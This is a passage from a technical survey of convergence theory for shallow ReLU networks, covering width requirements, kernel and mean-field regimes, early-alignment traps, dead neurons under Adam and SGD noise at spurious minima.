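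### Classification needs far fewer neurons

Classification is easier because the network only has to get the sign of each output right. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, consider labels of +1 and −1 and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))). Their result requires a positive margin γ, which measures how strongly an infinitely wide network can push every example towards its correct label at once if each neuron moves by at most a fixed distance while its activations stay frozen. The margin is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, and it can't exceed ½.

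To bring the average training loss over the run below ε with probability 1 − 3δ, gradient descent needs a width of

65,536 (√(2 ln(4N/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸

The number of examples appears only inside a logarithm. For 10,000 examples, ε = δ = 0.01 and the largest possible margin, the formula gives about 2.2 billion neurons. Using 10,000 times as many examples raises this by only 27%. The theorem greatly improves how the width scales with the number of examples, but its constants are far too large to describe real networks.

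The margin γ can itself depend on N. For random labels it can shrink to about 1/√N, and the width needed for the guarantee then grows as N⁴. The margin stays much larger when the labels follow a pattern. On a noisy version of the XOR task, for example, it is at least of order 1/ln N. Ji and Telgarsky prove that some polynomial dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable for any proof that starts by separating the examples with the network's initial gradients. In the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues, the width for ReLU networks is still of order 1/γ⁸, and their own result for L layers multiplies it by L¹⁶.

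### Logarithmic width for nearly perpendicular inputs

Regression can also succeed at a width logarithmic in the number of examples, N, if the inputs are only weakly correlated. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that 4 ln(N/ε) neurons are enough for gradient flow to reach zero loss with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, that is 47 neurons.

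The logarithm comes from requiring that each example have at least one neuron that starts out active on it and has an output weight with the same sign as the target. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so all n neurons fail a given example with probability (¾)ⁿ. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, this requirement is necessary and sufficient for reaching zero training loss. If they are nearly perpendicular, the other examples change each neuron too little to leave any example without a suitable one, and the loss keeps falling exponentially, at a rate of at least order 1/N.

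The result holds for both large and small starting weights, so it doesn't depend on the kernel regime. But each output weight must start at least as large in magnitude as the length of its neuron's input weight vector, which keeps the output weight's sign fixed. The inputs must also be nearly perpendicular, which random inputs are only if their dimension d is at least of order N², where N is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that means billions of dimensions, whereas a CIFAR image has 3,072.

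*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) recovers the logarithmic width for exactly orthogonal inputs and very small initial weights. In this setting, neurons turn and grow one after another, which is very different from the kernel regime.

### What such a network fails to learn

The usual objection to the kernel explanation is that it describes a network that learns no useful features, where a feature is what a hidden neuron responds to. If the activations hardly change from their values at random initialization, training only finds a good way to combine nearly fixed random features. Town and colleagues call this regime unrepresentative of practice.

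In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) prove a limit on models of the form u₁f₁(x) + … + uₖfₖ(x), where the features fᵢ are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and training chooses only the coefficients uᵢ. The target is a single ReLU neuron with a constant term, and the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions. For a suitable target, an average squared error of at most 1/50 requires k × max|uᵢ| to grow exponentially with d, so the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in d.

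By contrast, gradient descent on an actual ReLU neuron easily learns such a target under Gaussian inputs, at least without the constant term. A theory of training that covers only random features therefore can't explain even this case. The theorem does set a strict standard, because the target's weight vector has length d². This makes w·x typically of that size, so an error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. Yehudai and Shamir also show that wide networks in this regime can learn low-degree polynomials.

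This is consistent with the guarantee of Du and colleagues, which covers only the training loss. A wide enough network can fit any N examples of a ReLU neuron's output exactly, just as it can fit random targets, and still give wrong outputs on other inputs. The kernel regime gives guarantees on new data for some targets. Arora and colleagues bound the test error by √(2 y·H⁻¹y / N), using the limiting H. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, y·H⁻¹y is 3 if both targets are 1, and 6 if the targets are 1 and −1. On the digits and photographs, the bound is much smaller for true labels than for random ones.

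In a different defense from 2022, Razborov grants that the criticism has some basis but argues that a simplified case is the natural place to build tools, since evidence of convergence outside the kernel regime was fragmentary or purely experimental for regression. Dana and colleagues and Town and colleagues have since proved convergence outside that regime, though only for special data.

### Why this does not explain one or two extra neurons

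The kernel regime cannot explain why adding one or two neurons helps a student that already has as many neurons as its teacher. Those experiments use the population loss, so the number of training samples N is effectively infinite, and no finite width satisfies bounds that grow with N.

A condition such as n ≥ N² also doesn't explain why adding a single neuron to a 17-neuron student greatly raises its success rate, because the condition hardly distinguishes between widths of 17 and 18.

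The weights also have to move much further than in the kernel regime, where each neuron's movement shrinks as the network gets wider. A student neuron has to turn from a random direction to that of a teacher neuron, which changes its weights by an amount comparable to their own length.

The key inequality in the kernel proof is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition |∇L|² ≥ λ₀L, which holds as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least ½λ₀. Safran and colleagues showed that this condition also fails near the global minima of a student with extra neurons.

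## Can the starting weights trap even a very wide network?

Yes, small starting weights can trap a ReLU network of any width when the dataset is finite. The neurons turn towards a few shared directions before the network has fitted anything, which can leave no neuron pointing where a better fit needs one. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that this happens at any width on a family of three-point datasets that two neurons could fit exactly. This result seems to contradict a theorem in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018), under which an infinitely wide network can only converge to a global minimum.

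### A network as a cloud of neurons

Chizat and Bach write the network as an average over its neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) (a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙ·x))

In the kernel regime, each neuron moves less as the network gets wider. If the output of a network with n neurons is instead scaled by 1/n, and training is sped up by a factor of n to compensate, the distance each neuron moves doesn't shrink with width, so a very wide network can still learn features. Theorists call this the mean-field regime, after the physics of systems in which each particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

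The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so a set of points (aᵢ, wᵢ), one per neuron, describes the whole network. As n grows, these points fill out a continuous cloud. The loss is a convex function of the cloud, because mixing two clouds in some proportion mixes their outputs in the same proportion. But gradient descent only moves each neuron a little at a time and can't mix clouds, so convexity alone doesn't rule out traps.

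The force on a neuron comes from the function

G(w) = average over the data of (y − f(x)) max(0, w·x)

G(w) is positive if the network's output is too low, on balance, on the inputs that activate a neuron with weights w. Growing a neuron lowers the loss if its output weight a has the same sign as G(w). Training stops once G and its slope are zero at every neuron in the cloud. The cloud is a global minimum only if G is zero in every direction, including those in which no neuron points. At a trap, G is non-zero in some direction, but no neuron with the right sign points that way.

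Chizat and Bach prove that training cannot settle in such a trap if the starting cloud of neurons covers all directions. Under their smoothness assumptions, neighbouring neurons move at similar speeds, so no gaps open in the cloud and it keeps covering every direction. Near a trap, some neurons therefore point in a direction where growth lowers the loss. A neuron's speed is proportional to its size, so these neurons grow exponentially and move the network away from the trap. If training converges, it must converge to a global minimum.

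The theorem assumes that the flow converges, which Chizat and Bach expect but could not prove. It also requires a technical regularity condition on G that is hard to check. For finite networks, the theorem implies that the loss gets arbitrarily close to the minimum if the width and the training time are both large enough, but it doesn't give a sufficient width or a rate of convergence.

Their simulations suggest that a modest width can be enough. With a ReLU teacher of four neurons and two-dimensional Gaussian inputs, a student with 5 neurons failed, while students with 10 and 100 succeeded. On several synthetic problems, including a 20-neuron teacher with 100 inputs, students with slightly more neurons than the teacher succeeded. Training only the output weights, with the neurons' directions fixed, is a convex problem, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the input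 dimension.

### Conditions for ReLU

The gradient for a ReLU neuron jumps when its input weights pass through zero, which violates the smoothness assumptions. Chizat and Bach avoid this by replacing each input weight θ with θ|θ| and fixing the signs of the output weights. They also assume that the inputs are spread out with a probability density instead of sitting at a few points.

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) covers the ordinary ReLU network. The input distribution must again put little probability on or near any line or plane, and each output weight must start no larger in magnitude than its neuron's input weight vector. Under these conditions and some technical ones, the loss tends to its minimum exactly when G converges to a single limit.

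Under gradient flow, the neurons' average squared size can grow at most linearly with time, because the total drop in the loss limits how far they can travel. The proof shows that if G converged to a nonzero limit, neurons in the right directions would grow exponentially, which would contradict this bound. The limit must therefore be zero, which means that the loss is minimal. One of the proof's technical conditions, on the critical values of the limit, holds for two-dimensional inputs but may fail in eight or more dimensions.

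Wojtowytsch also cites a result that, with d inputs, the loss for general targets cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)), where t is the training time. For 100 inputs, halving the loss at this rate would take about 24 million times as long as the training so far. Convergence in theory may therefore be of little practical use unless the target has helpful structure.

In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (May 2026), Petit, Poon and Peyré extended the conditional theorem to GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, to networks with several outputs, and to a single layer of attention heads, the parallel units that transformers use to combine information across a sequence. For each cloud that is not a global minimum, they construct an "escape region", an open set of weights in which neurons keep growing as long as the network stays close to that cloud. A starting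 cloud with neurons everywhere, such as one with Gaussian weights, always has some neurons in this region. They still assume that training converges, and they require a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU on a finite dataset.

### Early alignment

On a finite dataset, small starting weights can leave neurons pointing in only a few directions. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) describes how this happens. When the starting weights and the step size are both tiny, each neuron first turns towards one of these directions while the training error stays roughly constant, and the error falls only afterwards.

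The equations for a single neuron show why. While the network's output is close to zero, the error on each example is simply minus its target, so a neuron with input weights w and output weight a obeys

dw/dt = a D(w) and da/dt = w·D(w), with D(w) = (1/N) Σ yₖ xₖ

where the sum runs only over the examples on which the neuron is active. The other neurons don't appear in these equations. If a and w are of similar size, the neuron's direction changes at a speed that doesn't depend on that size, whereas growing from a tiny size to a noticeable one takes a long time. The neuron has therefore nearly finished turning before it affects the output.

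When the network's output is zero, G(w) equals w·D(w). Neurons with positive output weights turn towards local maxima of G over directions, and neurons with negative output weights turn towards local minima. At these maxima and minima, D(w) lies along the same line as w, unless the neuron ends up dead. Boursier and Flammarion call these D(w) extremal vectors. Each activation pattern has at most one extremal vector, and most datasets for which researchers have described the whole course of training have one or two in total.

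Boursier and Flammarion proved this with explicit bounds. They start each neuron with weights of size about λ/√n, which gives the network's output the mean-field factor 1/n. They assume that G has no saddle points and that each output weight is at least as large in magnitude as its neuron's input weight vector, so its sign never changes. If λ is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width, then after a time proportional to log(1/λ) nearly all neurons have either aligned or died, and all are still small.

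Early alignment does not always stop a network from reaching a low loss. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, trained 50 neurons on a toy dataset in the plane. The neurons that did not die gathered around two directions, which were enough to fit that dataset. The loss then dropped sharply twice and came close to zero.

### Three points that defeat any width

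Take the inputs −0.99, 0 and 0.99, with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Appending a 1 to each input gives every neuron a bias. Two neurons can fit the data exactly:

f(x) = max(0, 0.05 + 95x/99) + max(0, 0.05 − 95x/99)

Training from small weights instead ends at a constant prediction of 0.7, with absolute errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 and an average loss of 0.09.

A neuron's input weights have two components, one for x and one for the bias, so an angle describes its direction. At zero degrees, a neuron has only a positive bias and outputs a constant. The table shows where a neuron with a positive output weight turns while the network's output is near zero. Neurons on the two sides of zero degrees behave as mirror images.

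| Angle from the constant | Active on | Movement of a positive neuron |
|---|---|---|
| below 45.3° | all three inputs | turns towards 0° |
| 45.3° to 90° | the middle and one end | turns towards 42.0° |
| 90° to 134.7° | one end | turns towards 44.7° |
| above 134.7° | none | never moves |

A neuron that starts active on only one of the end inputs turns past 90 degrees, becomes active on the middle input too, and continues towards 42 degrees. Before reaching it, the neuron crosses 45.3 degrees, becomes active on all three inputs, and then turns towards zero. Every neuron with a positive output weight that isn't dead ends up computing nearly a constant. About a quarter of randomly oriented neurons start dead. Neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data and shrink.

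Boursier and Flammarion divide training into three phases, and the alignment just described is the first. In the second, the aligned positive neurons grow together and act as one neuron. In this example, if each neuron's output weight starts equal in magnitude to the length of its input weight vector, their combined output s obeys

ds/dt = 2s (0.7 − s)

This equation describes an S-shaped curve. The output stays near zero for a long time, then rises from 10% to 90% of its final value within about 3 units of time. On other datasets in the family, the neurons also change direction while they grow, which makes the proof harder, but they stay close to parallel.

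In the last phase, the network converges exponentially fast to the best linear fit. The proof uses a local version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, in which the loss is measured from its value at the trap instead of from zero.

No remaining neuron can improve the fit. The constant output of 0.7 is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. A positive neuron active at only one end would help. For example, adding a small multiple of max(0, x) lowers the average loss at a rate of 0.099 per unit. But every positive neuron has either left those directions or died. Neurons with negative output weights may remain, but they could help only by lowering the middle without lowering the ends too much. The middle input is exactly halfway between the other two, so any neuron active there is also active on at least one end, and the gain in the middle never exceeds the damage at the ends.

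The theorem covers more than this dataset. The nine numbers that describe the three points can each vary within an interval, so the failure doesn't depend on an exact coincidence. The proof uses three properties of the data:

- All inputs have positive dot products with one another and all targets are positive, which leaves only one direction for positive neurons to align with.
- A single neuron trained on the data stays active on every example.
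- Adding a neuron with a negative output weight to the best linear fit only increases the loss.

At very small widths, training can exceptionally end with a worse result. If no positive neuron is active on any example at the start, the output shrinks to zero and the average loss ends at 0.335.

Whether the end point is a local minimum depends on the starting weights. If each output weight starts strictly larger in magnitude than its neuron's input weight vector, no output weight can reach zero, and the end point is a local minimum. If the two magnitudes start exactly equal, some neurons can shrink to zero. The end point is then a saddle, because regrowing such a neuron in a suitable direction would lower the loss, but gradient flow from these starting weights still converges to it.

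### What the experiments add

The trap can also occur on datasets that Boursier and Flammarion's theorem does not cover. They trained 200,000 neurons with λ = 0.001 on one such dataset of three points, with targets 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at the inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125. After two million steps of gradient descent, the network had settled on the least-squares line, with an average loss of about 0.088.

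The other experiment used 40 random inputs between −1 and 1, with targets from a teacher network with eight neurons. This time the input and output weights were independent Gaussian draws, as is common in practice, so some output weights could change sign during training. The network still ended up equivalent to only five neurons. It missed two small bumps in the teacher's function because by then no neurons pointed in the narrow ranges of directions that could produce them.

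According to Boursier and Flammarion, starting weights of this kind would have avoided the trap in the three-point example, because some output weights change sign during early alignment, which keeps all directions covered. Leaky ReLU would also avoid it if the network is wide enough for the given λ, because no neuron is completely inactive and some neurons turn arbitrarily slowly. The 40-point run shows that changing the starting weights in this way does not work on every dataset.

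Both experiments used the same width and starting scale, so they don't show how either affects the outcome. The evidence about width comes from the theorem, whose threshold for λ doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

### Why the two theorems do not conflict

The starting weights in the three-point theorem cover all directions when the network is infinitely wide, and they can satisfy Wojtowytsch's condition on their sizes. The difference from Wojtowytsch's setting is the data. On three points, the force on a ReLU neuron jumps whenever the neuron becomes active or inactive on an example, and these jumps split the cloud of neurons.

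In the example, a gap opens between positive neurons at 134.7 degrees. A positive neuron just above this angle is dead and never moves. One just below it is active on a single input and turns away at full speed, about 27 degrees per unit of time. The gap widens until no positive neurons are left between 45.3 and 134.7 degrees, where the missing neurons would have to be. With a smooth activation or a continuous spread of inputs, the speed would fall gradually to zero near the boundary, and some neurons would always remain in the gap.

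Small starting weights also make neurons collapse onto one direction under Gaussian inputs, as with the two-neuron students that stall at a saddle. The collapse is temporary because the force on a neuron varies smoothly with its direction, so small differences between neurons persist and grow.

### Why the scale matters

In the three-point example, the outcome depends on whether all the positive neurons become active on all three inputs before the errors change sign. If output weights and input weights start equal in size, the last positive neurons take about 7.4 units of time to do so. With λ = 0.001, the output takes about 10 units to reach half its final value, so all the positive neurons are active on all three inputs by then. With λ = 0.1, the output takes only about 4 units. In a wide network, some positive neurons are then active on only part of the data when the errors change sign,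 and they can grow and bend the function. Widening the network doesn't help because it changes neither time.

In the kernel regime, at the other extreme, neurons barely turn, so the directions they cover at the start stay covered. A wide enough network in this regime fits the same three points, but its neurons learn few features. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice, though it is harder to analyze than either extreme.

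They also argue that the traps may hurt only the training loss. The constant 0.7 is the best fit a single neuron can achieve on the three points, and the five-neuron function in the other experiment appeared to be about the best that five neurons could do. A network that stops at a simple approximation may predict new data well, especially if the targets are noisy. Boursier and Flammarion report that their later work confirms this for data from a linear model.

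No one knows how common such failures are on ordinary data. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that these failures occur in many settings with at least as many examples as input dimensions. For structured data, they expect the number of alignment directions to stay fixed as the dataset grows. A network confined to those directions would then eventually have too few distinct neurons to fit every example.

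### Kinks that start in the wrong place

Wide networks can also get stuck when the starting weights are of ordinary size, if all the biases start at zero. Holzmüller's thesis showed this for one-dimensional inputs. In *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) explain why the kinks, which all start at x = 0, stay near there, and extend the result to randomly drawn data.

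Until a kink reaches a data point, the network's output on the data depends on four numbers, the slope and the intercept of the line on each side. The errors in the slopes shrink at a rate proportional to the width n, because all n output weights adjust the slopes at once, while the errors in the intercepts shrink at a rate that doesn't grow with n. If the best line on each side passes through the origin, the intercepts hardly need to change, so the fit is complete almost at once and the biases barely move.

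Each bias moves by at most about n^(−3/2). A kink's position is minus the bias divided by the input weight, so a kink can move a distance of order 1 only if its neuron's input weight is as small as n^(−3/2). The chance of this is about n^(−3/2) for one neuron, and so about n^(−1/2) for at least one of n neurons. Holzmüller and Steinwart ran 10,000 trials for each width, and the share in which a kink reached a data point fell roughly as n^(−1/2).

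The result also applies when the dataset grows. Suppose the inputs avoid a small interval around zero, the best-fitting line on each side passes through the origin, and the true curve is not made of two such lines. If the width grows with the number of examples N, but more slowly than N, the probability of getting stuck tends to 1. The error then doesn't approach its lowest possible value, even though the networks become wide enough to approximate the true curve as closely as desired. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent.

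The requirement that the lines pass through the origin is restrictive. When Holzmüller and Steinwart added a constant Δ to every target, the chance of a kink escaping stayed low only up to a width of roughly 1/Δ. But adding three points to any one-dimensional dataset with no input at zero is enough to meet the requirement. Someone who can add training examples could therefore sabotage training, and would be more likely to succeed on a wider network.

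The failure also occurs when inputs have more than one dimension. Holzmüller and Steinwart placed 33 points on 11 rays from the origin, three per ray, at distances 0.9, 1 and 1.1 with targets 1, −2 and 1. They trained networks of 128 to 8,192 neurons, 1,000 times at each width. Wider networks had fewer runs in which any kink reached a data point, though such runs were more common than with one-dimensional inputs. Even in these runs, the loss often did not drop below the best value possible with a separate straight line on each ray.

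The theorem of Chizat and Bach does not apply to these starting weights because they never cover all directions. With one input and a bias, a neuron's direction can be any point on a circle, but zero biases start every neuron at one of only two points. Random biases avoid this particular trap by spreading the kinks over the data at the start, and a wide enough network can then fit the examples without moving the kinks. Holzmüller and Steinwart caution that such a network may still predict new data poorly.

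### A case where small starts succeed

Early alignment helps when its few directions are the ones that the solution needs. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train two ReLU neurons, in both layers, to reproduce a linear function v·x of Gaussian inputs:

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) − a₂ max(0, w₂·x)

Since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), the fit is exact when a₁w₁ = v and a₂w₂ = −v. The loss also has infinitely many bad stationary points, at a₁w₁ = (c + 1)v and a₂w₂ = cv for every c > 0 and every c < −1. At these points both neurons are active on the same half of the inputs, so the output is correct on that half and zero on the other. The loss is |v|²/4, half the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

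These points are saddles where the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue but no negative ones, so the usual argument that small deviations grow and carry training away doesn't apply. Gradient descent converged to one of them when the output weights were fixed at 1 and −1 and both neurons started near 1.5v.

Small starting weights avoid the trap. While the output is near zero, the force that turns a neuron is the average of (v·x) x over all inputs, with inputs that leave the neuron inactive counted as zero. This average is v/2 whatever the neuron's direction, because the Gaussian distribution is the same on both sides of any plane through the origin. The neuron with the positive output weight therefore turns towards v and the one with the negative output weight towards −v, as the exact solution requires. Both then grow, and in the final phase they converge to that solution exponentially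 fast.

Tinaz and colleagues prove this for gradient descent with a small step size on a finite dataset, with high probability over the data and the starting weights. The starting weights need only be "moderately small", meaning below a fixed multiple of √|v| that doesn't depend on the input dimension d. The number of examples must be at least a constant multiple of d, which is the minimum possible up to the constant. With that many examples, the dataset resembles the full distribution closely enough for small starting weights to work.

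The theorem also requires the two output weights to start with opposite signs. In experiments with 100 inputs and random signs, runs got stuck only when the two signs matched, which happens half the time. For example, if both output weights stay positive, the network can never output a negative number. With n neurons and independent random signs, the probability that all the signs are the same is 2¹⁻ⁿ, or 12.5% for four neurons. Wider networks typically reached a perfect fit. In a run with four neurons, no single neuron matched v or −v, but the contributions of the neurons with positive output weights added up to v, and those of the others to −v. The proof covers only two neurons, and Tinaz and colleagues leave wider networks to future work.

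## Do the noise in SGD or a different optimiser change the outcome?

SGD noise or a different optimiser usually doesn't change the outcome. SGD with small steps follows nearly the same path as gradient flow, so it ends in the same spurious minima. Adam and related optimisers compute their steps differently, but they cannot revive a dead neuron. Larger steps make SGD noisier, which can help it escape some spurious minima, but not those where the noise is zero.

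### Where the noise comes from

For a single example x with target y, the gradient for an active neuron's input weights is

aᵢ (f(x) − y) x

and it is zero for an inactive neuron. The noise in SGD is the difference between this gradient, averaged over the one or few examples drawn, and its average over all examples.

The gradient on each example is proportional to the error on that example. At a perfect fit all the errors are zero, so SGD stops whichever example it draws, and close to a perfect fit the noise is small. At a spurious minimum only the average gradient has to be zero. Suppose the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) have targets 0, 0 and 1. A network that is linear on the data fits them best by outputting ⅓ on all three. For an output weight of 1, the three gradients are (⅓, 0), (0, ⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓). They add up to zero, but SGD applies them one at a time, so the weights keep moving.

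That movement does not always lead out of the trap. In one example, the output weights are fixed at 2 and −2, which allow a perfect fit, and the input weights start at (13/12, 13/12) and (11/12, 11/12), which give the best linear fit. Let V be the difference between the two input weight vectors and h the step size. Drawing the first or second example multiplies the matching component of V by 1 − 8h. Drawing the third adds 2h(1 − V₁ − V₂) to both components. If h is below ⅛, neither component of V ever becomes negative and their sum never exceeds 1. The two weight vectors always add up to (2, 2), so all their components stay at ½ or above. Both neurons therefore always remain active on all three inputs, whatever order the examples are drawn in.

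At other bad stationary points, SGD has no noise. In the two-point dataset, a network whose weights are all positive fits the input 1 exactly and has no neuron active on −1. Both single-example gradients are zero even though the loss is 2, so SGD stops just as gradient descent does. The single neuron studied by Lai and colleagues gets stuck in the same way, since on each example it either fits the target or is inactive. The bad saddles that Tinaz and colleagues describe for a linear target also have no noise, because the network's errors all occur on inputs that activate neither neuron. SGD has noise at a bad stationary point only if some badly fitted example activates a neuron.

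### Leaving a saddle and leaving a minimum

Very little noise is enough to escape a saddle where the loss has negative curvature −μ in some direction. A deviation of size s in that direction grows like e^(μt), so it becomes large after a time of about (1/μ) log(1/s). Making the noise ten times smaller adds only 2.3/μ to this time, or about 3.9 units of time at the collapsed saddle of two neurons with perpendicular teachers.

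At a strict minimum the slope pushes every small deviation back. In one dimension, if the curvature is λ and the gradient noise has standard deviation σ, SGD's position spreads around the minimum with a standard deviation of about

σ √(h / 2λ)

If the spread is roughly Gaussian, the probability of being a distance r from the minimum is of order e^(−λr²/(hσ²)). Halving the step size h squares this already small probability, so escape takes large steps or a very long noisy run.

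Huang and colleagues made small random changes to trapped networks, a test that can distinguish a minimum from a saddle. But they made only one such change per run and then trained without noise, so the test doesn't measure how much sustained noise is needed to escape a minimum.

The formula suggests that noise helps more when the student has an extra neuron. At the spurious minima Safran and Shamir found for 17 to 19 teacher neurons, the smallest curvature was about a fifth as large with one extra neuron as at matched width, so the same noise would spread the weights about 2.3 times as far along the flattest direction.

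### Small steps follow gradient flow

Huang and colleagues also analyzed one-pass SGD, which draws a new example at every step. They wrote equations for the overlaps between neurons, as they had for gradient flow. The gradient changes the overlaps at a rate proportional to the step size η. The noise adds a term proportional to η² and to the squared error averaged over inputs that activate both neurons.

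This term appears only in the overlaps of student neurons with one another. A random step is as likely to raise a student neuron's overlap with a teacher neuron as to lower it, so those changes average out. But each random step also adds its own squared length to the student neuron's squared length, and these additions accumulate.

With step size η, SGD takes about 1/η steps to cover a fixed distance, and the noise contributes an amount of order η over those steps. If η tends to zero as the input dimension grows, the noise term vanishes and SGD's path converges to that of gradient flow, so SGD also gets trapped in the families of anti-aligned minima.

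With a fixed step size, the noise term is positive at a spurious minimum and zero at a perfect fit, so it slightly shifts the point where training gets stuck. A small enough shift should not remove that point, because an attracting fixed point survives small changes to the equations. When the input dimension is very large, the overlaps follow deterministic equations even at a fixed step size, so SGD cannot escape by chance. In a few dozen dimensions, the overlaps still fluctuate, and SGD could sometimes escape.

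### Four training rules for one teacher

For a teacher with 17 perpendicular neurons, Huang and colleagues compared four training rules, running each from 10,000 random starts. The table gives the share of runs they counted as reaching a global minimum.

| Training rule | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, input weights only | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
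| Gradient descent, both layers | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
| Input weight vectors of fixed length | 14.12% | 58.35% | did not converge |
| Input weight vectors of fixed length and perpendicular | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

The first three rules differ by less than one percentage point at the same width. The paper doesn't explain the 77.50%, which conflicts with its main figure of 99.63%. The 99.63% is more plausible because training both layers gives 99.48%.

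The fixed-length rule removes the part of each gradient that would lengthen or shorten a neuron. At matched width this helps small networks, perhaps because the teacher's neurons have the same fixed length. With eight neurons, 95.13% of runs succeeded, compared with 86.09% for ordinary gradient descent. The advantage almost disappears by 17 neurons.

With spare neurons, the rule prevents a perfect fit because a spare neuron cannot shrink to zero. The 58.35% is therefore the share of runs with a loss below 0.1 rather than zero loss. With two spare neurons, the lowest loss that Huang and colleagues found was about 0.355.

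The last rule also keeps the student neurons perpendicular to one another, as the teacher's are. The usual spurious minima cannot exist under this rule, because the other neurons cannot tilt or lengthen to compensate for an anti-aligned one. Even so, after 20 million steps, 17 student networks had losses between 0.18 and 0.30, and their neurons' directions bore no clear relation to the teacher's. Two other networks succeeded. Huang and colleagues suggest that student neurons normally overlap for a while as they find their teacher neurons, and that this rule prevents the overlap.

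The comparison has no row for Adam or for SGD with large steps, so it doesn't show how often either would escape.

### Why Adam cannot revive a dead neuron

Adam scales each weight's step using that weight's past gradients. A dead neuron's gradients are all zero, so Adam leaves its weights unchanged. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) use this to prove a theorem in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. It covers networks with bias terms and random initial weights, trained on distinct inputs from a bounded range.

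The theorem covers every update rule that leaves a weight unchanged as long as all its gradients have been zero. This includes SGD, SGD with momentum, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, with any sequence of step sizes. It does not include AdamW, which shrinks weights even when their gradients are zero. But shrinking all of a dead neuron's weights by the same factor leaves its input negative, so this decay would not revive it either.

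A shallow network with three permanently dead neurons cannot reach the best possible loss if that loss is above zero. If the three neurons worked, they could form a tent-shaped function that corrects the output on one example without changing the others. With N examples, the largest squared error is at least the average, so correcting it would remove at least 1/N of the loss. The network's loss is therefore at least N/(N − 1) times the best possible.

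For a network with n neurons in one hidden layer, the probability of ever reaching the best possible loss is at most

P(fewer than three neurons start dead) + P(the best possible loss is zero)

Do and colleagues prove that the first term is at most e^(−ρn)/ρ, for a constant ρ > 0 that doesn't depend on the width. If the network is too small to fit the data exactly, the second term is zero, and the chance of reaching the best loss falls at least exponentially as the width grows.

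For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers between −1 and 1, and each neuron's weight and constant are independent standard Gaussians. A neuron is dead on the whole range if its constant is less than minus the absolute value of its weight, which happens with probability ¼. The chance that fewer than three neurons start dead is 53% for 10 neurons, 9.1% for 20 and 0.009% for 50.

The effect weakens quickly in higher dimensions. With two inputs in the same range, the probability that a neuron starts dead everywhere is about 11%. With ten inputs, it is below 0.002%, and a network would need more than 200,000 neurons to have three such neurons on average.

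The theorem also doesn't show that the final loss is bad. For 1,000 examples, the guaranteed gap from three dead neurons is only about 0.1% of the best loss. Do and colleagues stress that SGD may still reach losses close to the best one. If a network is wide enough to fit the data exactly, the second term is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore compatible with guarantees of zero training loss for very wide networks.

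A second bound concerns whole layers. If every weight and constant leading into a later hidden layer starts negative, that layer outputs zero on all inputs and blocks the gradient to everything before it. For L hidden layers of at most l neurons, the chance of reaching a positive best loss is at most

(1 − q^(l(l+1)))^(L−1)

where q is the probability that a weight starts negative. With one hidden layer the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, so it says nothing about shallow networks. Negative weights cannot reliably silence the first hidden layer, because the raw inputs may be negative too.

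### Where SGD provably succeeds

*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that SGD reaches a global minimum when a plane separates the two classes and the neurons are leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope α instead of zero on negative inputs. It also proves that the trained networks predict new data well, even when they have many more weights than examples.

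A version of the classic argument for the perceptron, a single-layer classifier, shows why the leak matters. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, the labels y are +1 and −1, and some vector v satisfies y(v·x) ≥ 1 on every example. Half the n output weights are fixed at 1/√n and half at −1/√n, and SGD trains the input weights from zero with the hinge loss. Each time SGD meets an example with positive loss, it moves every neuron at least a little in a direction that helps separate the classes. The total movement in such directions grows in proportion to the number of corrections, while the length of the full weight vector grows only like its square root. Both can hold only if the number of corrections is at most

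(|v|²/α²) (1 + 2/h)

After that the loss is zero on every example. The bound doesn't depend on the number of neurons or examples. For ordinary ReLU neurons α is zero and the bound is infinite, because a correction doesn't change the weights of an inactive neuron. The 2017 paper therefore excludes ReLU, whose loss has spurious local minima in this setting.

Wang (2018), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, adds random noise to SGD. The modified method trains a ReLU network of any width to a global minimum on linearly separable data, even though the loss has infinitely many bad local minima. The added noise is needed because SGD's own noise is zero for a neuron that is inactive on every training example.

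For leaky ReLU, *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (2021) drops the requirement that the classes be perfectly separable. It shows that SGD, from any starting weights, does almost as well on new data as the best linear classifier, even if an adversary has corrupted some labels. The paper leaves open whether SGD can also match more complex classifiers.

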